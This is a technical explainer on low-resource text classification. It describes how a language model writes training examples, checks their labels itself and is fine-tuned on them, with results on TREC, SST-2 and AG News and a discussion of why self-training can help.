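# Training a text classifier on examples a language model writes and checks itself

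## Training a text classifier from a handful of labelled examples

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, sorting a news story by topic, or matching a customer's message to the request behind it. Developers usually build a classifier by training it on labelled examples, which are texts paired with their classes. This works well with thousands of examples, but developers often have only a few.

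A text classifier can sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. "Where is Mount Etna?" calls for a location, and "Who painted Guernica?" calls for a person. TREC, a public set of factual questions that researchers often use to test classifiers, has six such classes in its coarse version. Suppose a developer has four labelled questions for each class, 24 in all, and no unlabelled questions, because the service that will receive questions has not opened yet. Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019) note in *Do Not Have Enough Data?* that the developer of a new chatbot may start with two, three or five examples per class, and sometimes with none. Classification with only a few labelled examples per class is called low-resource classification. This shortage of labels can arise in English as easily as in a rare language.

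A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can supply extra training examples. The model writes more questions for each class, then classifies them itself. The developer discards any question that the model assigns to a different class from the one it was written for, and trains the same model on the rest. Patwa, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Low-Resource LLMs Classification with PEFT and Synthetic Data*, tested this procedure with four real examples per class. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how well simpler methods perform with the same 24 questions.

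### The ordinary options and their costs

Zero-shot prompting requires the fewest resources. The developer gives the model an instruction that lists the six classes, followed by the question to classify. This needs no labelled examples, and the prompt stays short.

In-context learning puts the 24 labelled questions into the prompt, ahead of the new one. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with conventional classifiers trained on the same examples, over six datasets. When the examples were relevant to the text, the language models behaved much like the classifiers. On average they behaved more like nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a text the label of the examples most similar to it, than like logistic regression, which fits a boundary between classes. When the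 examples were not very relevant, the language models did better than the classifiers, probably because they could use what they had learned in their original training.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. For each labelled example, the training program measures how much probability the model gives to the correct class and shifts the weights slightly to raise it. Afterwards the prompt needs no examples. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and adding to a weight matrix *W* the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The layer then computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx* (up to a constant scaling factor), and training changes only *A* and *B*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, training changes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4%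 as many.

Patwa and colleagues measured these options on TREC with Vicuna, an open model from 2023, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights.

| Method | Labelled questions per class | Labelled questions in each prompt | Accuracy, 7 billion | Accuracy, 13 billion | Inference time, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 s |
| In-context learning | 4 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.9 s |
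| LoRA | 4 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.28 s |
| LoRA | 25 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.28 s |

Picking one of six classes at random would score about 0.17, so the instruction alone did not help the smaller model. The same 24 labels helped more as examples in the prompt than as data for fine-tuning. But in-context learning processes the examples again for every question it classifies, which tripled the time here, while LoRA processes them only during training. With 25 labels per class, LoRA was both the fastest and the most accurate method, but the developer with only four per class cannot get that result.

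Prompts also get longer, and so more expensive, as the number of classes grows. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, found that accuracy on two-class tasks levels off after about 16 to 32 examples in the prompt, while tasks with more classes need more. For CLINC150, a dataset of 150 kinds of user request, ten examples per class would mean 1,500 examples in every prompt. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, judged that impractical and left in-context learning out of the tests on that dataset.

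Vicuna is an old model, but newer tests have found the same ordering. Qu tested in-context learning with a small open model on TREC and on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics. At two and three examples per class, in-context learning beat two fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, by a wide margin. By ten per class, at least one of the fine-tuning methods had caught up on each dataset.

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) looked for the crossing point more directly, by giving small models more and more labels until they overtook large general ones. On TREC, fine-tuning took 30 labelled questions in total to beat prompting without examples and 250 to beat in-context learning, or 600 after allowing for variation between repeated runs. The developer's 24 examples are fewer than any of these. TREC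 is also one of the easier cases. On SST-2, where the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the crossing points were 350 and 9,000.

All of this assumes that the large model handles the language well. On Maltese, *MELABenchv1* (2025) found that smaller fine-tuned models did much better than prompted models on most tasks, although including a single example in the prompt narrowed the gap.

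### Why fine-tuning fails on a few examples

Fine-tuning can go wrong in two opposite ways, and with 24 examples both are close at hand.

A model underfits when training has changed it too little. LoRA normally starts with *B* at zero, so before training the model gives its zero-shot answers. If the training steps are too few or too small, its answers stay close to those. A model overfits when it has learned to label its examples using features that don't carry over to new text. If all four location questions begin with "Where", the model may learn to identify location questions by that word. This rule fits the training set perfectly but misses "What city hosts the Louvre?", which also asks for a location. Many rules fit 24 questions perfectly, and the questions alone do little to steer training toward the right one.

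The usual defence against overfitting is to set some labelled examples aside and stop training when accuracy on them begins to fall. This hardly works with so few labels. Setting aside one question per class leaves 18 for training and 6 for measuring accuracy, so each of those 6 changes the measured accuracy by 17 points. Good training settings are hard to choose for the same reason, and the choice matters. Qu reports that LoRA's default configuration fell more than 20 points short before a small search for better settings.

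Patwa and colleagues attribute LoRA's poor results on four examples per class to underfitting or overfitting, without establishing which. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 0.55 before any training and 0.51, no better than chance, after training on eight reviews. Their 100 passes over the data could have caused overfitting by repeating the same eight reviews so often, or underfitting because, at their batch size, 100 passes gave only 100 updates to the weights. They also kept LoRA's settings fixed, so some of the shortfall may come from the settings rather than from the shortage of labels.

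### Wrong labels, random and patterned

More examples would help with both problems, and a language model can write hundreds of them. A synthetic example is a text that a model has written to fit a given class, together with that class as its intended label. The text may not fit the class. For example, when asked for questions about locations, Vicuna wrote one asking who is called the Father of Geometry, and the answer to that is a person. The label error rate, *p*, is the share of synthetic examples whose intended label is wrong.

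Wrong labels in training data are called label noise, and the harm they do depends on more than *p*. Suppose the model writes 100 questions for each class, and 10 of the 100 location questions are mislabelled, so *p* for that class is 10%. If the noise is random, the 10 have little in common: one asks for a date, another for a person, another for the meaning of a word. Each has dozens of correctly labelled counterparts elsewhere in the training set, which outweigh it. If the noise is patterned, the 10 share a form, such as "Who founded Rome?", that never appears under the person class. Every training example of that form then has the wrong label, and a classifier that fits this data will mislabel every such question as a location question.

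Real generated data can look much more like the second case. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, had the language model GPT-2 write pairs of sentences with a set degree of similarity, then judged 100 of the training pairs by hand. Only 47% of the pairs that should have meant the same thing did. Of the pairs meant to be on completely different topics, 41% were still somewhat similar, as GPT-2 often just flipped words, pairing "Closed roads in Armenia" with "Open roads in Azerbaijan". To correct this, they added pairs of sentences drawn at random from the dataset, which almost never have anything in common, and labelled them "different". Without these extra pairs, the trained model's average score on one group of similarity tests fell from 76.1 to 70.9. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the errors plainly depended on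 the class requested.

### Self-labelled text and self-written text

Training a model on its own judgements is much older than having it write its own examples, and the two are easy to confuse. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical method, in which a classifier trained on the few labelled examples assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to a pool of real, unlabelled texts. The program keeps the pseudo-labels for which the classifier's margin exceeds a threshold, adds those texts and their pseudo-labels to the labelled set, trains a new classifier as if the pseudo-labels were true, and repeats.

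When a model only labels a pool of existing texts, the texts are real and only the labels can be wrong. The developer with 24 questions and no pool cannot do this. If the model writes the texts too, it starts from a label and writes a text to fit it. The label can still be wrong, and even a correctly labelled synthetic question may be unlike anything a user would ask. Repeating the cycle can make the texts less varied, a form of what researchers call model collapse. It is also less obvious what a model could learn from text it wrote itself, and theories of self-training only partly address this.

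Synthetic text also has the advantage that the developer can choose how much to add for each class. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues compared adding pseudo-labelled real queries with adding generated ones on ATIS, a set of airline queries in 17 classes, starting from five labelled queries per class. BERT, a pre-trained network then in wide use, scored 53.3% when trained on the labelled queries alone, 54.5% with the pseudo-labelled queries added, and 75.7% with sentences written by GPT-2 added instead. It still reached 73.2% when they discarded the intended labels of the GPT-2 sentences and had the classifier label them. Since most of the gain remained without the intended labels, a likelier source is the balance between classes. Most ATIS queries belong to a single class, so a random draw of real ones adds little to the other sixteen. The LSTM, an older type of network, did better with the real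 queries, scoring 40.1% against 33.7% with the generated ones.

### Early history, 1965 to 2022

None of the systems described here is current. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learned to detect a recurring pattern by "using its own output instead of a teacher". It never converged to the optimal detector but in practice did almost as well. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings. For "plant", Yarowsky used the nearby words "life" and "manufacturing" to label about 2% of 7,538 real occurrences, then trained a classifier on those and used it to label the rest in rounds. Over twelve words, the best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for training on hand-labelled text. Yarowsky warned that a misleading clue could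 become entrenched, which is a form of patterned noise.

LAMBADA, a 2019 system by Anaby-Tavor and colleagues presented at a conference in 2020, introduced generated text to this task. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on the few real examples and used it to generate ten times as many sentences as needed. A classifier trained on the same examples then kept the sentences whose intended class it predicted with the most confidence. On a 50-class version of TREC with five examples per class, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 60.3% to 64.3%.

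*GPT3Mix* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) added texts written and labelled by GPT-3 to real training examples. On the six-class TREC dataset, this raised BERT's accuracy from 32.1% to 47.7% with 0.1% of the real training data, but lowered it from 67.0% to 60.5% with 1%.

By 2022, researchers were training classifiers entirely on synthetic text. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroGen*, trained tiny classifiers on 200,000 generated examples per task with no human labels, and these usually did better than prompting the generating model directly. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, kept only the texts to which the generator gave the highest probability, and matched strong methods that used 32 real labelled examples per class. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) found that classifiers trained on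 ZeroGen's data got rapidly worse after several passes through it, as they began to fit wrong labels. These studies all used one model to generate the text and a separate classifier to learn from it, whereas Patwa and colleagues used a single model to write the examples, check them and learn from them.

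## The generate, check and fine-tune procedure

Patwa and colleagues used one model for all three steps so they could tell where any improvement came from. If a stronger model had written the examples, the improvement might have come from that model's knowledge. They thought the model could already classify the texts, since it did fairly well with a few examples in its prompt, and that fine-tuning failed because it made poor use of so few examples. The model could also use the same examples as patterns for writing more.

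For the developer with 24 labelled questions in six classes, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a class, such as location, and put its four labelled questions into a prompt that asks for more questions of that class.
2. Sample new questions from the model. Each one takes the chosen class as its intended label.
3. Delete duplicates and malformed texts, meaning those that are too short or too long.
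4. Put each remaining question into a second prompt, which holds all 24 labelled questions, and have the model predict its class.
5. Discard the question if the predicted class differs from the intended label.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until every class has its quota of new questions.
7. Fine-tune the same model with LoRA on the 24 real questions together with the new ones.

In their main comparison, Patwa and colleagues set the quota at 21 synthetic examples per class. That would give the developer 126 synthetic questions and 150 training examples in all. The quota keeps the classes equal in size even if the check rejects far more questions from one class than from another.

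### The two prompts

A language model works by continuing a text, and both prompts rely on this. The writing prompt breaks off where the next question should begin. For the location class, it could look like this:

> These questions all ask for a location. Write more of them.
>
> - Where is Mount Etna? → location
> - What city hosts the Louvre? → location
> - *(two more labelled location questions)*
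> - *(the model writes a new question here)*

The checking prompt shows examples of every class in random order and breaks off where the label should be:

> Decide whether the question asks for an abbreviation, a description, a thing, a person, a location or a number.
>
> - Who painted Guernica? → person
> - Where is Mount Etna? → location
> - *(22 more labelled questions, making four for each class)*
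> - Who is called the Father of Geometry? → *(the model writes a class here)*

Patwa and colleagues print the prompts they used for SST-2, the film-review dataset, and these follow the same pattern. The writing prompt contains four positive reviews and a request for more. The checking prompt contains eight reviews, four from each class, followed by the generated review.

The checking prompt leaves out the intended label, so the model has to work out the class from the question and the examples. If Vicuna labels the question about the Father of Geometry "person" instead of the intended "location", the program discards it. The program also discards a good question whenever the model misclassifies it, and keeps a bad one whenever the model repeats in checking the mistake it made in writing the question.

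### Settings

Patwa and colleagues chose Vicuna because it ranked highest among openly available models on a public leaderboard at the time. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program drew each token at random from the 50 most probable, at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and 1.0 leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would have made the questions less erratic but more alike.

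For fine-tuning, Patwa and colleagues set LoRA's rank to 8, so the matrix *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows. They set the scaling parameter, alpha, to 32, so the layer multiplies the product *BA* by 32/8 = 4 before adding it. To guard against overfitting, they used a dropout of 0.1, which switched off a random tenth of the inputs to the added matrices at each step. They trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on four graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which was modest equipment even then.

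The researchers kept these settings fixed and did not refine the wording of the prompts, so they avoided favouring their own method by tuning it. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds and different real examples, and reported the average. They described the variation between runs as negligible but gave no figures for it.

### Results on three datasets

Patwa and colleagues published their results in May 2024 using a model from 2023, so the scores do not show what a current model would reach. The comparisons between methods are more useful than the scores. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version first and the 13-billion-parameter version second.

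| Method | Real examples per class | Synthetic examples per class | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0 | 0 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| In-context learning | 4 | 0 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| LoRA | 4 | 0 | 0.51 / 0.84 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.35 / 0.64 |
| LoRA | 25 | 0 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Generate, check and fine-tune | 4 | 21 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 |

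The paper's text gives a score of 0.84 for the new method on TREC with the 7-billion-parameter model, but its table gives 0.79. The table is probably right, because a later experiment in the paper also uses 0.79, and 0.84 is the table's score for LoRA with 25 real questions per class.

In every column, fine-tuning with the synthetic examples scored 9 to 47 points higher than LoRA on the four real examples alone. It also beat in-context learning by 6 to 19 points in four of the six comparisons and tied in one.

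It lost on SST-2 with the 7-billion model, scoring 0.90 against 0.95 for in-context learning. That is twice as many mistakes. In-context learning left little room for improvement there, since even LoRA trained on the whole SST-2 training set reached only 0.97. A developer in that position would choose the fine-tuned model only for its speed. Inference times, in seconds and again with the smaller model first, were:

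| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0.6 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 4.36 |
| All the other methods | 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.5 / 1.83 |

In-context learning took between two and five times as long as the fine-tuned classifier. The new method takes extra time earlier, when the language model writes and checks the examples. The check itself uses in-context learning, so each candidate question goes through that slower process once.

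LoRA trained on 25 real examples per class is a harder comparison, because the amount of training data is the same and only its origin differs. Patwa and colleagues describe their method as comparable or slightly worse. That is fair for five of the six comparisons, where the method ranged from 5 points worse to 2 points better. But on TREC with the 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.81 against 0.93. Adding 21 synthetic questions per class to the original four raised accuracy by 19 points, compared with 31 points for adding 21 real ones. The larger model was much better than the smaller one at classifying TREC questions from examples in the prompt, but after training on its own questions it was only 2 points ahead.

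### The effect of the check

To see how much the check mattered, Patwa and colleagues also trained on the synthetic TREC questions without filtering them. Accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.79 after filtering. They also read 125 unfiltered questions and found that 33 (26%) had the wrong label. Among 125 questions that had passed the filter, 5 (4%) had the wrong label. With samples this small, the true label error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 35% before filtering and from 2% to 9% after it, assuming the questions were drawn at random.

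More of the improvement came from adding synthetic questions than from filtering them. LoRA scored 0.49 when trained on only the four real questions per class. Adding unfiltered synthetic questions raised the score by 19 points, even though about a quarter of their labels were wrong, and filtering them raised it by another 11.

Both figures could have more than one cause. The filtering step also removes duplicates and malformed texts, so if the experiment skipped the whole step, some of the 11 points may be due to that simpler clean-up. Some of the 19 points may be due to longer training, since 100 passes through a larger dataset update the weights more times.

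On SST-2, Patwa and colleagues found no wrong labels among the synthetic reviews, and filtering did not change the accuracy. The check can only help where the model makes labelling mistakes, and a model asked for a negative film review is unlikely to write a positive one by accident. TREC's classes are easier to confuse, because a question can mention a place, or sound like general knowledge, and still ask for a person.

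### Limits that the authors found

Adding real examples always improved accuracy, but adding synthetic ones often brought no clear benefit, which Patwa and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. To measure variety, they counted the distinct trigrams, or runs of three words, in the SST-2 reviews. Small sets of real and synthetic reviews had similar counts, but as the sets grew, the count rose more slowly for the synthetic reviews, all of which the model writes from the same four examples.

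The vocabulary also differed. Among positive reviews, "stunning" and "delightful" were prominent only in the synthetic text, while the subtler "compelling" and "solid" were prominent only in the real text. A classifier trained mostly on synthetic reviews would therefore have many examples of effusive praise to learn from and fewer of restrained praise. The label check doesn't correct this, because a review full of superlatives is still correctly labelled as positive.

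Patwa and colleagues also expect the method to fail on tasks that a few examples cannot convey, because the model relies on in-context learning both to write examples and to check them. For the same reason, the method needs a model that already works well in the language of the texts.

Their last concern is bias. A model may associate certain names or dialects with certain classes because of its original training. If it writes examples that reflect this association, it may also approve them, and fine-tuning could then strengthen the association. They did not measure the size of this effect, but they recommend listing the likely biases for the application and checking the generated data for them.

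### Two ways to check a label

Developers now use two main label checks. One is to reclassify the text and compare the new label with the intended one, as Patwa and colleagues did. The other is to show the model the text with its intended label and ask it to accept or reject the pair.

Reclassifying suits tasks with a short list of classes. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of the options affects a small classifier's answers, used this method to build test data. A language model wrote ten texts for each label, then labeled each text in a separate call without seeing the intended label. The program discarded any text whose two labels differed.

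How many texts survive the check depends on the task. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of how the number of options affects such a classifier, 195 of 240 candidates survived for a set of topics (81%), and 716 of 773 survived for an HR task (93%). At 81%, a developer who wants 21 questions per class would need to generate about 26. A high survival rate is weak evidence of good labels when the same model writes and checks the texts, so a model from a different family also labeled the survivors in the study's test sets. Its labels matched the existing ones for 94.4% of the topic texts and 96.7% of the HR texts.

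A mismatched text can be relabeled instead of discarded. *PromptMix* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write texts on the border between two classes, such as a text mostly in one class and partly in another, and then to relabel them. Discarding mismatches would have removed many of the borderline texts the system was designed to produce.

The accept-or-reject form is more convenient when there are too many possible labels to list. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (Monfared, Flek and Karimi, 2026) uses it for reviews whose labels name each thing the review comments on and the sentiment towards it. A label might be positive for the gnocchi and negative for the cheesecake. The model that wrote each review also judged whether the review's label was correct, answering "OK" or "NOT OK". A separate check tested whether the review contained the required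 terms word for word. If a review failed either check, the system discarded it and wrote another.

An independent model then judged how often the reviews matched their intended labels. For the part of the task that involves finding the terms, 78% matched, compared with 44% of reviews written from a single prompt without checks. For the part that involves only sentiment, 80% matched, compared with 73%. Monfared and colleagues also used a more elaborate writing process for the checked reviews, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

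An accept-or-reject prompt can check more than a text's label. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write texts in 11 languages and judge whether each was acceptable, using criteria such as whether it was entirely in the requested language. They also checked a subset by hand. Reclassifying the texts would miss many such faults, because a text that is clumsy or in the wrong language can still have an obvious class.

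Reclassifying can fail to filter out texts that belong to no class. If the model writes "Thank you for your help" as a location question, the checking prompt still requires one of the six classes, and the model may happen to choose location. An accept-or-reject prompt lets the model reject the text. It also takes less compute when there are many classes, because it can describe only the intended class instead of showing examples of every class. However, the model sees the intended label before judging, which may encourage it to accept.

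A model that checks its own texts may be very lenient. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, had four models judge their own texts. On a topic classification task, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rejected 21% of its texts and the 70-billion version rejected 0.9%. The 4-billion version of Gemma 3 rejected 24% and the 27-billion version rejected 10%. The larger models may have written better texts, or they may have been less likely to reject bad ones. We can't tell which from these rates, because each model judged only its own texts.

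Anikina and colleagues read the rejected texts and found that many were related to the requested class but didn't really belong to it. A text about travel expenses, for example, is only indirectly about travel. Others were ungrammatical or in the wrong language. Those are reasonable grounds for rejection, but reading the rejected texts does not show how many bad texts the models accepted.

### The design in current use

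Developers still generate and check examples this way, with much stronger models. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used Qwen3.8-27B to write short messages for tasks such as routing support requests and judging their urgency. The same model then chose an answer for each message without seeing the intended one, and they kept only the messages where the two answers matched. They note that this check cannot remove an error the model makes in both writing and checking.

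Unlike Patwa and colleagues, Khan and Misri trained a separate classifier, Laya, which has about 395 million weights, so the large model does not have to run for every message. They also trained on far more data, 2,818 synthetic messages. But their test messages came from the same model and passed the same check as the training messages, and no human labelled any of them. Patwa and colleagues measured accuracy on the datasets' official test sets, which is a harder test of whether synthetic examples prepare a classifier for real text.

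Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, also used a single model, but for a different task. They started with real questions in mathematics, science and programming, without their answers. The model wrote several solutions to each question, judged them itself, and was then trained on those it had accepted. Because there are no fixed classes to compare, the check has to accept or reject each solution. To make this strict, they required a solution to pass three different checks, each repeated several times, without a single rejection.

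For a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, this raised the share of new problems solved at the first attempt by 16.7 percentage points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming. Training the same model on its unchecked programming solutions made it worse than before. On TREC, by contrast, using unchecked questions had still been much better than using none.

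## How a model can improve on examples it wrote itself

The developer supplies 24 labelled questions, and people add no further information after that. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna's accuracy on TREC rose by 30 points when questions it had written were added to the 24. As Huang, Block and colleagues point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), such self-improvement seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory which implies that processing a model's own output cannot add information the model lacked. The usual answer is that models contain "hidden knowledge", which training makes easier to use. This doesn't explain where the knowledge is hidden or how training on self-written examples makes it easier to use.

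### When training on its own output changes nothing

Suppose a model gives a question's label a probability of 0.7 of being "location" and 0.3 of being "person", and the developer draws training labels at random with those probabilities. Each "location" label raises the model's score for location by an amount proportional to 0.3, and each "person" label lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The "person" label changes the score more but is drawn less often, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

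Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the general version. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of an output *y*, training on *y* moves the weights in the direction ∇log *p*(*y*). Averaged over the model's own outputs, this is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1.

They then had a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights answer 3,000 questions, fine-tuned it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The model became more confident, mostly because they trained on each answer twice, and partly because they never sampled the least likely words. In a single run where they trained on each answer once and allowed any word to be sampled, the model's answers stayed as varied as they were at the start.

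So any improvement has to come from a difference between how the model produces its training data and how it learns from it. The procedure of Patwa and colleagues has several such differences. Its prompts contain labelled examples, which the fine-tuned classifier does without. It also checks the labels, makes repeated passes through the data, and uses dropout.

### Moving the prompt into the weights

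The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 0.16 on TREC with only an instruction in its prompt and 0.60 with 24 examples added. Its weights hadn't changed, so the model already had much of the ability, and the examples brought it out. Context distillation trains a model to give the same answers without the examples as it gives with them. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher receives the prompt.

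This differs from fine-tuning on the examples directly. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which proposed an early form of context distillation, illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while fine-tuning on the list would make the model more likely to write similar lists. In the same way, a model can infer the class from four location questions in its prompt, but fine-tuning on them may only train it to recognise those four.

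In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) compared the two approaches on turning English questions into database queries. Their model, Incoder, wrote additional questions and answered them with labelled examples in its prompt. The researchers then trained it to give the same answers without the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct queries.

| Method | 4 labelled examples | 8 labelled examples |
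|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (teacher) | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| No examples, before training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No examples, after context distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning directly on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |

With eight examples, the student almost matched the teacher and beat direct fine-tuning by 9 points. This is the best evidence that self-written inputs can help a model learn more from a few real labels.

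Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities, whereas Patwa and colleagues kept only the class name. If only the class name is kept, a question with a 0.99 probability of being about a location gets the same label as one with a probability of 0.55, and the student never learns that the second was doubtful. In *Cartridges* (2025), a method for storing long documents in compact form, matching the probabilities instead of training on the generated text alone raised a translation score from 24.9 to 33.2. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a newer variant, in which the student writes a response without the context and is then trained to move its probabilities towards the teacher's. This variant should matter more for long responses than for a single class name.

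The result also depends on what the teacher sees. In an experiment on learning new facts, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports 89% accuracy when the teacher saw both an article and a worked answer, and 75% when it saw only the article. Another model may be a better teacher than the student's own. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well different teachers' training signals pointed towards correct answers. For a student with 0.6 billion weights, the best teacher was the student's own model with a correct solution in its prompt. For a student with 1.7 billion weights, on a set of yes-or-no questions, an outside model with 8 billion weights was better. The proposed explanation is that the smaller student could not use what the large model knew.

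In context distillation, a student that copies its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher. This limit is consistent with the result on SST-2, where the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did worse than in-context learning, but not with the result on TREC, where the fine-tuned model was 19 points ahead. Snell and colleagues note that a student that learns from several different prompts can do better than the teacher does with any one of them. The TREC classifier does learn from several, since each class has its own writing prompt and the check uses another. But the size of the gap suggests that something else also helped.

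### Averaging out scattered errors

A student can be more accurate than its training labels if the errors are scattered among similar texts. For example, a teacher might see ten similar questions that all ask for a location and label eight "location" and two "person". A student that treats similar questions alike has to give all ten the same label. It fits the training labels best by answering "location", which matches eight of them and corrects the other two.

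Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that this works under certain conditions. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes to each can produce the same input. Their main condition, expansion, is that any sufficiently small group of inputs within a class, together with its neighbours, is at least *c* times as large as the group alone, where *c* is greater than 1. The wrongly labelled inputs in a class, if there are few enough of them, must then have correctly labelled neighbours.

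Their theorem also requires that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong and that the expansion factor is above 3. The classifier must fit the labels while paying a penalty for giving neighbours different answers. Its error rate then satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × old error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *μ*.

Here *μ* is the share of inputs that a small change could move into another class, and *c* is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class.

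Suppose the ten questions represent a whole class, every question is a neighbour of every other, and the other classes look the same. The two mislabelled questions have a neighbourhood of ten, so *c* is 10/2 = 5. If *μ* is zero, the new error rate is at most 2/4 × 20% = 10%. Both errors disappear in this example, but the guarantee is weaker because it also has to cover less favourable cases.

If every class had the 26% error rate of the unfiltered TREC questions, *c* could be at most 3.8, and the theorem would guarantee only that the error falls to about 19%. At the 4% rate after filtering, *c* could be as high as 25, so averaging could remove a much larger share of the errors.

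Patterned errors violate the expansion condition. If mislabelled questions such as "Who founded Rome?" have only each other as neighbours, the group does not expand at all. It is also doubtful that classes are well separated for short questions, as the condition on separation requires, since "Where was Lincoln born?" and "When was Lincoln born?" differ by one word and belong to different classes.

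Wei and colleagues tested their assumption on images, not text. Patwa and colleagues' procedure also has no explicit penalty for inconsistent answers, though neural networks tend to treat similar texts alike, which may have a similar effect. But 100 passes through a small dataset also give the model many chances to memorise individual wrong labels.

### Noise that keeps the student from copying

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) had already addressed the copying problem for images. One model, the teacher, labelled a large pool of photographs, and another, the student, learned from those labels. The researchers noted that a student that gives exactly the teacher's probabilities has nothing left to learn from them, so they made the student's task harder. The teacher labelled clean images, while the student had to reproduce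 those labels from distorted versions, with random parts of its network switched off.

Distorting an image pushes the student to give the same answer for every version of it, much like the consistency penalty of Wei and colleagues. Switching off parts of the student's network instead makes the student match the complete teacher with only part of its own network. The complete teacher behaves like an average of many smaller networks.

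To measure the effect, they removed the noise in stages for the teacher-labelled images, using a teacher and student of the same size.

| Training | Accuracy with 1.3 million extra images | Accuracy with 130 million extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Self-training with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Without distorted images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |

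With the larger pool, self-training gained 1.1 points, and removing the noise lost 0.8 of them. With the smaller pool, self-training without noise gave no improvement. These effects are modest, and they come from experiments on real photographs, which carry information about the world that text written by the model itself may not.

Text is also harder than images to distort without changing the correct class. A slightly rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but changing one word of a question can put it in a different class. Patwa and colleagues' procedure uses dropout but doesn't distort the questions. Removing the examples from the prompt may serve a similar purpose, because the student has to reach the teacher's answer with less information.

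### Concentrating probability on preferred answers

A language model that writes one word at a time can miss the complete answer it would give the highest probability. Finding that answer may require an enormous search, but calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy. Huang and colleagues study ways to use this difference. In one method, a program samples 50 answers to each problem, keeps the one with the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. They call this sharpening because it concentrates probability on answers that were already likely under the model.

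For the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, this raised accuracy by 19% on difficult mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics, relative to its accuracy when it always chose the most likely next word. For Mistral-7B, the gain on difficult mathematics was 9%, with a wide margin of error. These are favourable cases because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best point during training.

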